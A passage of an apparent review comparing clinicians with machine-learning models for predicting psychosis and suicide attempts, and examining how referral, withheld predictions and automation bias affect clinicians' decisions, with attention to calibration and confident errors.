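In *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis*, Koutsouleris, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) followed 334 young patients at seven sites in five European countries. Half had recently developed depression, and half met criteria for a high risk of psychosis, such as mild or very brief psychotic symptoms. After a long first assessment, clinicians judged, yes or no, whether each patient was likely to develop psychosis. The researchers also trained one model on symptoms, childhood adversity and cognitive tests, one on genetic risk, and one on brain scans. They tested each model on sites left out of its training.

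The table covers the 246 patients followed for at least 18 months, 26 of whom developed psychosis. A few patients lacked some of the data.

| Source of the forecast | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 16 of 26 | 33 | 62% | 85% | 73% |
| Symptom model | 22 of 26 | 73 | 85% | 67% | 76% |
| Genetic model | 19 of 25 | 88 | 76% | 56% | 66% |
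| Brain scan model | 22 of 25 | 101 | 88% | 54% | 71% |
| Three models combined | 21 of 26 | 33 | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Three models and clinicians | 22 of 26 | 30 | 85% | 86% | 86% |

The clinicians forecast psychosis for 49 patients, nearly twice as many as the 26 who developed it. Koutsouleris and colleagues call the clinicians optimistic because they missed 10 of those 26 cases, but they were optimistic only in comparison with the single models, which forecast psychosis for between 95 and 123 patients. Some of the difference may reflect the thresholds that the clinicians and models used. Clinicians with a lower threshold for forecasting psychosis would also have found more cases and raised more false alarms.

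Combining the forecasts is a better test of whether clinicians and models make different mistakes, because it helps little if they fail on the same patients. Adding the clinicians' forecast to the three models found one more case and removed three false alarms, a small change even though that forecast was the most important input to the combined model. The gain was larger when the researchers trained and tested the models on all 334 patients. Adding the clinicians' forecast then raised the number of cases found from 18 to 21 and cut false alarms from 45 to 42.

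The mix of patients makes the task look easier than it would be in a clinic for people at risk of psychosis. Of the 26 patients who developed psychosis, 23 came from the high-risk group. Predicting psychosis for everyone in that group and nobody in the depression group would give a balanced accuracy of about 71% across all 334 patients, compared with 73.5% for the clinicians. Within the high-risk group, the symptom model's specificity fell to 40%.

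### Adding tests for some patients only

Genetic tests and brain scans are expensive, so Koutsouleris and colleagues searched for a sequence in which some patients could stop early. The best one started with the symptom model. For patients who continued, the next steps added the clinician's forecast to the model's output, then the genetic score, and finally the brain scan. About 41% of patients needed all four steps. Balanced accuracy was 86%, the same as when every patient went through all four.

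The cut-offs for going on to the next step were 25% and 100%. These appear to mean that the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted risk left the workflow at each step, and nobody left because of a high predicted risk. Three steps would then keep 42% of patients, close to the reported 41%. Koutsouleris and colleagues describe the workflow as a form of learned deferral, but on this reading it is closer to risk-triggered escalation. A patient with a confident forecast of psychosis still has every test, and the later steps mostly remove false alarms. The clinician's forecast is only one more input, so the clinician doesn't take over the case.

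Penalizing the number of tests produced a version that used fewer of them. In this version, 23% of patients needed all four steps, and balanced accuracy was 83%. Balanced accuracy fell to 80% when the penalty was so strong that no patient needed all four.

These savings are hypothetical, because every patient had already had the full assessment and the clinicians had used all of it to make their forecasts. Koutsouleris and colleagues expect clinicians to do worse in an ordinary, shorter appointment. They tested some of the models on patients from other studies, but did not test the combination of models and clinicians on them. They also warn that the results could be too favourable because there were only 26 cases of psychosis.

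### Suicide attempts after an emergency visit

In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,818 patients with psychiatric problems at a Boston hospital's emergency department. The treating clinician rated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months. Patients spent about 25 minutes answering questions and doing two reaction-time tests on a tablet, and an algorithm calculated a risk score from their earlier health records. Among those followed up, about 13% attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months, after adjusting for dropout.

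The table shows how well each source ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Within 1 month | Within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Self-report | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Self-report and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-report and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

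The standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to be meaningful. The clinician's judgement seems to improve on the records, at least for the first month, but adds almost nothing to the patient's own answers. Much of the clinician's contribution may therefore come from what the patient said in the interview, which a questionnaire can collect directly. Nock and colleagues point out that people often disclose more to a computer than to a clinician. The questionnaire could also be much shorter, because 20 of its items combined with the records did about as well as the full set.

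A service whose model uses only health records could therefore give patients with uncertain predictions a questionnaire first. If the model already has the patient's answers, a clinician who asks similar questions in an interview may not improve the prediction.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They rated the chance of an attempt if the patient received no treatment, but many patients presumably did receive treatment. A clinician who correctly saw a danger and prevented the attempt would count as having raised a false alarm. The study also left out patients who were too confused, psychotic or intoxicated to take part, and a clinician might learn more from observing such patients than from their answers to a questionnaire.

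Machine learning has a larger apparent lead in a comparison across many studies, but the evidence is weaker. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled results for 102 ways of predicting death by suicide, taken from 86 papers. The odds of suicide were higher among patients rated high-risk than among the rest, by a factor of 4.7 for clinical judgement (uncertainty range 2.1 to 10.9) and 11.6 for machine learning (6.0 to 22.3). The ranges overlapped widely, and the difference between methods was not statistically significant.

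The clinicians and the algorithms mostly judged different patients, and the analysis left out studies that tested a finished model on new people. Some of the machine-learning studies also counted clinic visits instead of people, which gives extra weight to people who visit often. Corke and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown machine learning to be superior. They also raise the possibility that suicide is largely unpredictable. In that case, most of the uncertainty would be data uncertainty, and a clinician would have little to add to an uncertain forecast.

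### Face-to-face screening and a model in the background

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, from 120,398 visits to a medical centre in Tennessee. The human assessment was more limited than in Boston. Nurses usually asked patients up to six set questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and the researchers turned the answers into a risk score. A model also calculated a score from each patient's health records, but staff did not see it. Patients attempted suicide within 30 days of 205 visits, or 0.17%.

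On the same ranking measure, the model scored 0.73, screening 0.82 and combinations of the two about 0.88. Much of the gain from combining them comes from better ranking of patients who would not be flagged anyway. When a service flags the top 5% of visits, the model alone finds 17% of the attempts, screening alone finds 73%, and the combinations find between 70% and 76%.

The combinations do better than screening when the service wants to flag 10% of visits. Most patients answer no to every question, so their screening scores are tied, and flagging the next group by screening score brings the total to about 24% of visits. The model breaks these ties, so the combinations could find slightly more attempts than screening did while flagging fewer than half as many visits.

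Wilimitis and colleagues also counted the attempts that only one method placed in its highest-risk tenth. Of 514 attempts within 180 days, screening alone caught 237 and the model alone caught 73. The ties probably inflate the screening figure, because its "tenth" was much larger than a tenth. Of the patients caught only by the model, a quarter had no recorded history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, compared with 7% of those caught only by screening, and more were men. Some of these patients may have denied suicidal thoughts when the nurse asked.

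In the psychiatric emergency department, the model did much better than screening on a measure that gives more weight to whether alarms are right, although that result is based on only 27 attempts. Screening did better in general emergency care and on the wards. Staff acted on positive screens, which may have prevented some attempts and made screening look less accurate than it was.

In another hospital, screening added very little. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) covers 26,896 visits by adults, nearly all American Indian, to an emergency department in the US Indian Health Service. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 visits within 90 days. Patients answered a few screening questions on paper or aloud, and the model used health records that included earlier screening results.

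| Who counts as at risk | Visits before an attempt or death found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Positive screen | 18% | 2.2% |
| Top 5% of model scores | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either of these | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both of these | 13% | 5.0% |

Requiring both a high-risk prediction and a positive screen works like a referral in which the model sends high-risk patients to a nurse, whose screening questions decide the result. It would remove about 80% of the model's false alarms, but also about 70% of its correct alarms. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring human performance on referred cases. However, these visits were selected because the predicted risk was high, not because the model was uncertain, and a few screening questions are no substitute for a full assessment. Goklish and colleagues note that nobody has validated the questions for American Indian patients.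 They recommend using the model to prompt a second look at patients who screen negative or whom staff forget to screen.

### Language models and psychiatric interviews

Clinicians might compare better with models at describing a patient's present symptoms than at predicting the future, which is hard for everyone. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, filmed interviews with an actor playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. They asked 108 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists in training, to watch one to three of the videos and rate 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. Ten language models rated the same symptoms from transcripts. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference answers.

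The average clinician rated 68% of the symptoms correctly, and individual results ranged from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1, which the researchers chose for the main comparison, rated 72% correctly. Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of ten models on the same three interviews inflates its score. The clinicians did better than GPT-5.1 when their answers were pooled, as their most common answer was correct for 77% of the 300 ratings.

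Clinicians tended to rate a symptom as present or absent when the interview didn't contain enough information to tell, while GPT-5.1 more often chose "not assessable" for symptoms that the experts could rate, partly because it had no video. For signs that have to be observed, such as restlessness or a blunted facial expression, it chose "not assessable" in 17 of 27 ratings, while the clinicians' most common answer was never "not assessable". In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine of these signs wrong. This matters for referral because a "not assessable" answer shows that the model lacks information, which a clinician who can see the patient may have.

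But "not assessable" was a poor guide to which symptoms needed a human. GPT-5.1 used it for about 70 of the 300 ratings and was wrong in 37 of those, so it was right nearly half the time. Even a rule that referred all 84 of the model's errors to clinicians would have left many uncorrected. More than 70% of clinicians rated the symptom correctly in 23 of those cases, but more than 70% got it wrong in 30.

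Lenz and colleagues also simulated referral in the opposite direction, with the model deciding when two clinicians disagreed. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. GPT-5.1 was right on 69% of the disputed symptoms in the depression interview, 71% in mania and 52% in schizophrenia. Choosing one of the two clinicians at random was right 41% to 46% of the time, but this is a very weak baseline, because a random choice between two different answers cannot average above 50%. Board-certified clinicians, a fairer comparison, scored 63%, 68% and 59%, though only three of them had rated the schizophrenia interview.

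### The missing figure

Some of these datasets could show how well clinicians predict outcomes when the model is unsure. Nock and colleagues have a clinician's rating and a model's probability for the same patients, and they also asked the clinicians how confident they were. They could sort the patients by the model's uncertainty and compare the clinicians' predictions with the model's at each level of uncertainty. Koutsouleris and colleagues could do the same for psychosis.

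The answer would be imprecise because only 26 patients developed psychosis. If 8 of them fell in the uncertain band and clinicians had identified 5 of those 8, the clinicians' sensitivity in that band would be 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 92%. An interval that wide could not show whether clinicians did better or worse than the model. Wilimitis and colleagues have more cases, but their data would allow this comparison only for a nurse's questionnaire, not for a psychiatrist's judgement.

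Clinicians' average accuracy doesn't show how accurate they are on the patients a model is uncertain about. In the psychosis study, clinicians had higher specificity than the model, but that advantage may have disappeared for patients with ambiguous symptoms, or grown if meeting the patient resolved the ambiguity.

### Combining judgements or dividing patients

The results on psychosis suggest that, instead of referring some patients, a service could use both the model's and the clinician's judgement for every patient. In principle, the best way of combining the two judgements is at least as accurate as the best way of dividing patients between model and clinician, because a combined rule can ignore either judgement for any patient. A service that divides patients discards the model's estimate for those it refers and never gets a clinician's opinion on the rest.

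The figures for clinicians and the symptom model show how much this could matter. The table treats their errors as independent, so among patients with the same outcome, each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is.

| Clinician's forecast | Model's forecast | Chance of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 12% |
| No | No | 1% |

When clinicians predicted psychosis without the model, 33% of those patients developed it. Adding the model would split these patients into one group with a 55% chance of psychosis and another with a 10% chance, and the two groups might need quite different care. The real gap in risk is probably smaller, because the clinicians and the model both relied heavily on the patient's symptoms and were likely misled by some of the same ones.

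Wilimitis and colleagues come closest to testing whether it is better to combine the two scores or to divide patients between them. One of their rules averaged the screening score and the model's score. Another used the screening score for patients who reported a warning sign and the model's score for everyone else. For attempts within 30 days, the second rule ranked patients slightly better (0.89 against 0.88), but averaging did better on the measure that gives more weight to whether alarms are right. The second rule divided patients by what they told the nurse, not by the model's uncertainty, and staff still had to screen everyone.

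The main objection to combining clinicians' judgments with model predictions is the clinician time it requires. In a psychiatric emergency department, a clinician sees every patient anyway, so adding a model's estimate takes little extra time. A service that sends questionnaires to thousands of people cannot interview them all, and may want a model so that it doesn't have to. A useful comparison would give combining and referral the same number of clinician hours, but none of these studies makes it. The stepwise workflow for psychosis comes closest, but it was designed to save tests and scans rather than clinician time.

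The clinicians' accuracy in these comparisons may underestimate what referral could achieve, because they did not know which predictions were uncertain and could not go back to those patients. In a working service, a psychiatrist with a doubtful case could phone the family, request a blood test or see the patient again the following week. However, the Boston results give less reason for optimism about forecasts of suicide.

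Wherever these studies combined human and machine predictions, a formula did the weighing, not a clinician who had read the model's estimate.

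## Experiments on how clinicians act when a model withholds its prediction

Simulations of referral assume that a clinician who reads "the model defers to you" will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states, about a quarter of whom were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The patients had acute respiratory failure, so the results may not apply to mental health care.

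### The hospital experiment

Participants read case descriptions, based on 45 real patients, that included each patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of the three, or none. For each condition, participants estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

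Each participant decided three cases without a model and then six with one. The researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see every score the model produced. For the other 134, the message that the model was deferring replaced 28 of the 135 scores. About 90% of the replaced scores were wrong. These participants still saw the scores for the patient's other conditions. For example, they might see that the model rated heart failure as likely and COPD as unlikely, but see no score for pneumonia. Before seeing these cases, they had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against the condition.

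The table shows how participants did on the 28 conditions with mostly wrong scores.

| Measure | No model | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

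Seeing the wrong scores lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points to 50%, a clear case of automation bias. When the scores were withheld, accuracy was 55%, still 7 points lower than without a model. That 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but Jabbour and colleagues compared both groups only with the cases decided without a model, so they did not test whether withholding the scores was reliably better than showing them.

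The kinds of error changed more clearly. With the scores withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatment about as often as without a model. However, they failed to give needed treatment 42% of the time, a statistically significant increase from 31% without a model. When they saw a wrong score, they failed to give needed treatment about as often as when the scores were withheld.

The value of withholding therefore depends on how bad a missed case is. At these rates, for 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that do not, clinicians would make 71 errors without a model, 96 with the scores shown and 83 with them withheld. Withholding would prevent about half of the errors that showing the scores adds. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier depression example, the penalties total 350, 465 and 461, and withholding prevents almost none of the added harm. Jabbour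 and colleagues cite evidence that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

The results for diagnosis are more favourable. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data. Withholding the model's prediction brought clinicians back to within one percentage point of their accuracy without a model. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers focus on treatment because it is what affects patients. That is reasonable, but the finding about missed cases would be stronger if it had also held for diagnosis, the outcome they chose in advance.

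The model also helped on the other 107 conditions, where about 91% of its scores were correct. Treatment accuracy on these was 76% without a model, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with some scores withheld. Weighting the two sets of conditions by their size gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Most of the overall difference between the two groups with a model comes from conditions whose scores both groups saw, so it may be due to chance. But a service could well find that a model with selective prediction improves treatment overall while clinicians miss more of the conditions for which it withholds a score.

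### Why did clinicians miss more cases?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take the message as a sign that the condition is absent. The diagnosis figures fit this explanation. When the score was withheld, clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer than they did without a model, as would happen if they required stronger evidence before diagnosing a condition. Participants had confirmed that they understood the message, but they could not continue the survey until they chose the right answer, and they may not have kept its meaning in mind.

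Another possibility is that the displayed scores drew attention to the other conditions. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure may treat that and stop looking for other causes. The same could happen in a mental health service whose model screens for several disorders. If the model withheld only the depression score for the woman with the thyroid condition and displayed a high score for anxiety, her clinician might accept anxiety as the explanation.

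The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) notes that automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Withholding a wrong prediction may make such errors more likely if clinicians have come to expect a prompt.

The order of the cases may also have contributed to the increase, because participants always decided the cases without a model first and may have been more tired or less careful by the time they reached the others. Order cannot explain differences between the two randomly assigned groups, but those groups failed to give needed treatment at almost the same rate. A third group that decided all nine cases without a model would have shown how much of the increase came from the message.

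Withholding the score may affect clinicians less if they have used similar tools. Among the 181 participants who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, withholding the score raised the rate of missed treatment by 13 points, from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose by only 2 points, from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The experienced participants were also older and more likely to be physicians, and "decision support tool" can mean something much simpler than a prediction model. Longer medical training alone did not appear to reduce the effect, since the rate rose by about 10 points among both physicians and the other clinicians.

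Participants also found the cases slightly harder when the model withheld a score. On a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4 ("very difficult"), the average rating was 1.17 without a model, 1.20 with all scores shown and 1.27 with some withheld. Clinicians made the wrong treatment decision for more than a third of these conditions, yet even the highest average is close to "not at all difficult", so the message did little to warn them that they might be wrong.

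### What the experiment leaves out

Jabbour and colleagues decided which scores to withhold by using the known diagnoses, which no service would have. A rule based on uncertainty would still show clinicians the model's confident errors and would withhold many correct predictions, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much withholding would help.

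Participants also worked from written cases. They could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A clinician who receives an uncertain depression case can interview the patient. The interview might undo any influence the message had, but it might not if the clinician starts it already thinking that depression is unlikely.

### An experiment in which the message helped

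In the wildlife study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, a message about deferral made people more accurate. The researchers asked 198 people online to look for animals in 80 photographs that the model had referred, half of which it had classified correctly. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages in the paper.

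| Information shown with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The researchers think the deferral message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not measure time or effort. The model's predictions lowered accuracy overall because a wrong prediction reduced it by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. The model tended to make errors on the same photographs that people found hard. When it was right, most participants already agreed with its prediction, so the prediction could correct few answers. When it was wrong, more participants disagreed and could be misled.

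Several differences in set-up could explain why the message helped here but not in the hospital experiment. Participants answered a single question about each photograph, so when the model's prediction was absent, no other predictions drew their attention away. The photographs with no message appeared in the same session as the others, after participants had learned about the model, so they do not show how people decide when no model is involved. Accuracy can also improve while people miss more animals, if false alarms fall by enough. Participants were only choosing an answer for a photograph, while the hospital clinicians were also deciding whether to start a treatment.

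Even with the message, the people were only slightly more accurate than the model. Without seeing its predictions, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had classified wrongly. At the same rates, they would classify about 60% of the full set of referred photographs correctly, about 2 points above the break-even point of 57.7%. The researchers do not expect their results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, although the two wildlife experts they tested also did better with the deferral message.

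### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Two experiments in psychiatry tested how clinicians respond to advice that may be wrong. Neither included a condition in which the system withheld its advice, but both are relevant to how much harm withholding could prevent.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose an antidepressant for hypothetical patients. Each clinician decided five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation, which was correct in eight cases and wrong in four. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine learning models. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, scoring the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0.

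Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the drop caused by wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Over all 12 cases with a recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation.

As a rough estimate from these figures, clinicians' average would have risen from 0.356 to 0.375 if the system had withheld all four wrong recommendations and clinicians had decided those cases as well as they did alone. That gain is small for a rule that never makes a mistake, and Jabbour and colleagues found the second condition doubtful. Clinicians would have gained far more by making better use of the correct recommendations.

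The scores are not a direct measure of good prescribing. A clinician who always chose a drug rated fair would have scored 0.5, well above the participants' average, so either the participants prescribed poorly or the experts' ratings were stricter than ordinary practice. All five hypothetical patients had a medical reason to avoid certain drugs, and clinicians may have overlooked these reasons in a quick online survey.

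Clinicians were about as confident when given wrong recommendations (an average of 3.62 out of 5) as when deciding alone (3.67). They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less useful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52). A service therefore cannot rely on clinicians to notice when they have been misled and ask for a second opinion.

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) studied psychiatrists' opinions of advice rather than their decisions. They showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees in Ontario summaries of clinical notes and treatment recommendations for a hypothetical patient with depression and social anxiety. Everyone saw the same material, but half believed it came from AI and half believed it came from the patient's psychiatrist. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries averaged 3.07 with the AI label and 3.48 with the psychiatrist label.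 Correct recommendations averaged 3.13 and 3.61 respectively, while wrong ones were rated low under both labels, at 1.75 and 1.86.

The participants evidently recognized bad advice when asked to assess it, but some errors were easy to spot, such as a recommendation to reduce the dose of a drug on which the patient was improving. Their preference for human advice may have little to do with AI, since the patient's own psychiatrist would know things about her that were not in the notes. Maslej and colleagues did not measure whether the advice changed participants' treatment decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians also preferred the correct recommendations, but the wrong ones made their choices worse.

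Scepticism may not protect patients either. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended antidepressant 34% of the time, compared with 5% among those "extremely familiar" with it. But Jacobs and colleagues found that more familiar clinicians tended to make worse choices and feel more confident about them. Clinicians who ignored the recommendations avoided the wrong ones but also lost the benefit of the correct ones, which were twice as common.

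### Automation bias in other branches of medicine

Experiments outside psychiatry have found larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

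The first 10 mammograms are important for selective prediction because a system that withholds its doubtful predictions is right more often about those it displays. Clinicians who use such a system for months have good reason to trust the predictions it displays, so the confident errors that remain could mislead them more easily. The hospital experiment could not reveal this because the researchers withheld nearly every serious error and participants saw only six cases with the model.

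*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) tested whether physicians correct a wrong classification when they see evidence against it. A supposed AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. Physicians who thought the system unreliable, or had a poor opinion of AI, were influenced as much as the others. In mental health care, a wrong prediction that a patient will respond to an antidepressant could similarly lead a psychiatrist to persist with the drug and interpret ordinary fluctuations as improvement.

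### What should the clinician see?

A service that refers the woman at 48% must decide what to show her clinician. One option is to show nothing about the model, but this works only if clinicians never see its predictions and referred patients join the ordinary waiting list. If clinicians normally see a score, they can tell from a blank space that the model has deferred, but they get no explanation of what that means.

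Withholding a prediction without explanation also leaves clinicians unaware of how common depression is among the referred patients. If the model is calibrated and the service refers patients whose predicted probability of depression is between 35% and 65%, about half of them will have it. A clinician used to seeing depression in one patient in ten might expect too few cases. The service could tell clinicians that the patient's answers were too ambiguous for a clear prediction and that many patients with similar answers are depressed. This might counter the tendency to read deferral as a "no", but none of these experiments tested such wording.

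The service could also show the uncertain prediction. The wildlife results count against this, but those participants saw only a yes-or-no prediction, which makes a probability near 50% look like a definite answer. A probability of 48% would hardly sway the clinician, though it might still be a distraction. A probability of 62% could push the clinician towards diagnosing depression before the interview begins.

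*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) objects to the usual choice between giving an answer and deferring, because experts may rely too much on the answer and get no help when the model defers. It proposes that the model provide written guidance instead and leave every decision to the expert. Experts then have help with the hardest cases too, but this saves less time than referring only the uncertain cases, because they still have to review every case.

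*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called guided deferral. A language model reads a report of a spinal scan and decides whether it describes a particular kind of narrowing in the spine. For each case, the model writes the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. The system refers the cases with probabilities closest to 50% to a clinician, along with this text. In one example, the model gives a probability of 60%. Its reason for the diagnosis is that the report describes a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve, and its reason against is that the report never names the condition.

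Strong and colleagues tested the guidance with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, on the 30 most uncertain cases. Participants first gave their own answer. They read the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's, and could then change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

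This last result is encouraging because the participants must have kept some correct answers of their own despite reading an argument against them. With only two possible answers, a participant who gave in to the model at every disagreement would have matched its accuracy exactly, and the participants did better than the model.

But the experiment does not show that the written reasons caused the improvement. Participants also learned that the model disagreed with them and got a second chance to answer, either of which could have helped. A comparison group that saw only the model's answer would have separated the effect of the reasons from these other effects. Participants who agreed with a wrong prediction never saw the guidance, so it could not correct errors they shared with the model. The task was also to interpret a report, where a careful second reading can settle the question, whereas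 the answer for the woman at 48% may not be in the text.

Written advice does not always help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology experiment in which physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Both gains could be due to chance. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong recommendations lowered scores most when they came with a list of the facts about the patient that supposedly supported them. The average score was 0.262 with this list and 0.298 without an explanation, but this difference could also be due to chance.

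Unlike those antidepressant explanations, guided deferral gives reasons on both sides and, in the pilot study, appeared only after participants had committed to an answer. Maslej and colleagues cite evidence that making people decide first can reduce their reliance on wrong AI advice, but note that nobody had explored this in psychiatric care.

For a referred patient, however, guidance may be most useful before the interview. If the model's output listed a thyroid condition as a possible cause of the woman's tiredness and poor sleep, her clinician could order a blood test and ask whether she still enjoys things. A clinician who read this only after recording a diagnosis would have to call her back. A service could give the clinician the unresolved questions before the interview and the model's probability afterwards, though the questions can also influence the interview.

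## Tests for confident errors, new populations and unequal referral

The wording of a referral message does not affect patients whom the service never refers, including some for whom the model made a wrong prediction with high confidence.

### Confident errors

A depressed pilot might answer "not at all" to all nine PHQ-9 questions because he fears losing his licence. Suppose a model then gives him a 2% probability of depression. An ensemble would not flag the error, because every network has learned from the same data that people with these answers are rarely depressed. The prediction may even be well calibrated. If 2% of people who score 0 are depressed, he is one of them, and his answers are the same as those of the other 98%.

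Even if its probabilities are perfect, a service will therefore miss some cases. A service that retains 1,000 people as "not depressed", with an average predicted probability of depression of 2%, should expect to miss 20 of them. If it misses 50, the probabilities are too low.

Accuracy on retained cases does not show this number. Suppose two services each retain 1,000 patients, of whom 60 are depressed.

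| Per 1,000 retained patients | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of depressed patients found | 83% | 33% |

For rare outcomes, missed cases should be reported as a share of all cases as well as per 1,000. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits with mental health or self-harm diagnoses* covers 2,069,170 visits, 899 of them followed by suicide within 90 days. The 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included 34.8% of the deaths. If a hospital had acted only on those visits, it would have missed about 586 deaths among the other 1.97 million, which is only 0.3 per 1,000 visits but 65% of all the deaths. The threshold was based on risk, not uncertainty, but a service can count missed cases the same way under either rule.

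Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested referral by uncertainty in intensive care. Their models used health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had, and withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. MedFuse, the strongest of the three existing models that combined both sources, scored 0.74 on the usual ranking measure over all patients and 0.71 on retained patients, averaged over the range of referral thresholds. Referral therefore made the ranking slightly worse. Part of the drop occurs because confident predictions about a rare condition are nearly all "no", so at high referral rates hardly any patients with the condition are left to rank.

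MedFuse's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2 percentage points over all patients, but 9 points among patients without the condition being predicted and 49 points among those with it. A perfectly calibrated model can also have a large gap among patients with the condition, so the 49 points don't by themselves show the severe miscalibration that Lechuga López and colleagues infer. For example, if a condition affects 8% of patients and a model gives everyone a probability of 8%, it is 92% confident in "no" for each patient and wrong about all those who have the condition, so the gap in that group is 92 points. The 49 points are better understood as a measure of confident misses, which matter for referral whether or not the model is calibrated.

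### When the population changes

A model's uncertainty does not necessarily rise when a service starts seeing different patients. Suppose engineers develop a questionnaire model in general practices where 10% of patients are depressed, and a hospital then uses it in a clinic where 30% are. Even if depressed people answer in the same way in both places, a patient whose probability of depression would be 5% in general practice has a probability of 17% in the clinic. The model still outputs 5%, so a rule that refers everyone between 10% and 50% does not refer this patient, although it should. Among 1,000 such patients, the service would miss about 170 cases instead of the expected 50.

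Differences in language or culture can also change the answers. If people in the new clinic describe depression mainly as pain and exhaustion, a model trained on people who talked about sadness could predict with high confidence that they are well.

Conformal prediction offers no protection, because its guarantee depends on new patients resembling those in the calibration set. In the earlier example with a 10% error level, 600 of 1,000 patients got a single answer, and up to 100 of those answers were wrong. Suppose that in a new clinic 20% of the sets lack the true answer, 600 of 1,000 patients still get a single answer, and no sets are empty. Then 200 of the single answers are wrong, or one in three. The service would still estimate one in six, because its formula uses the chosen error level of 10% instead of the actual 20%.

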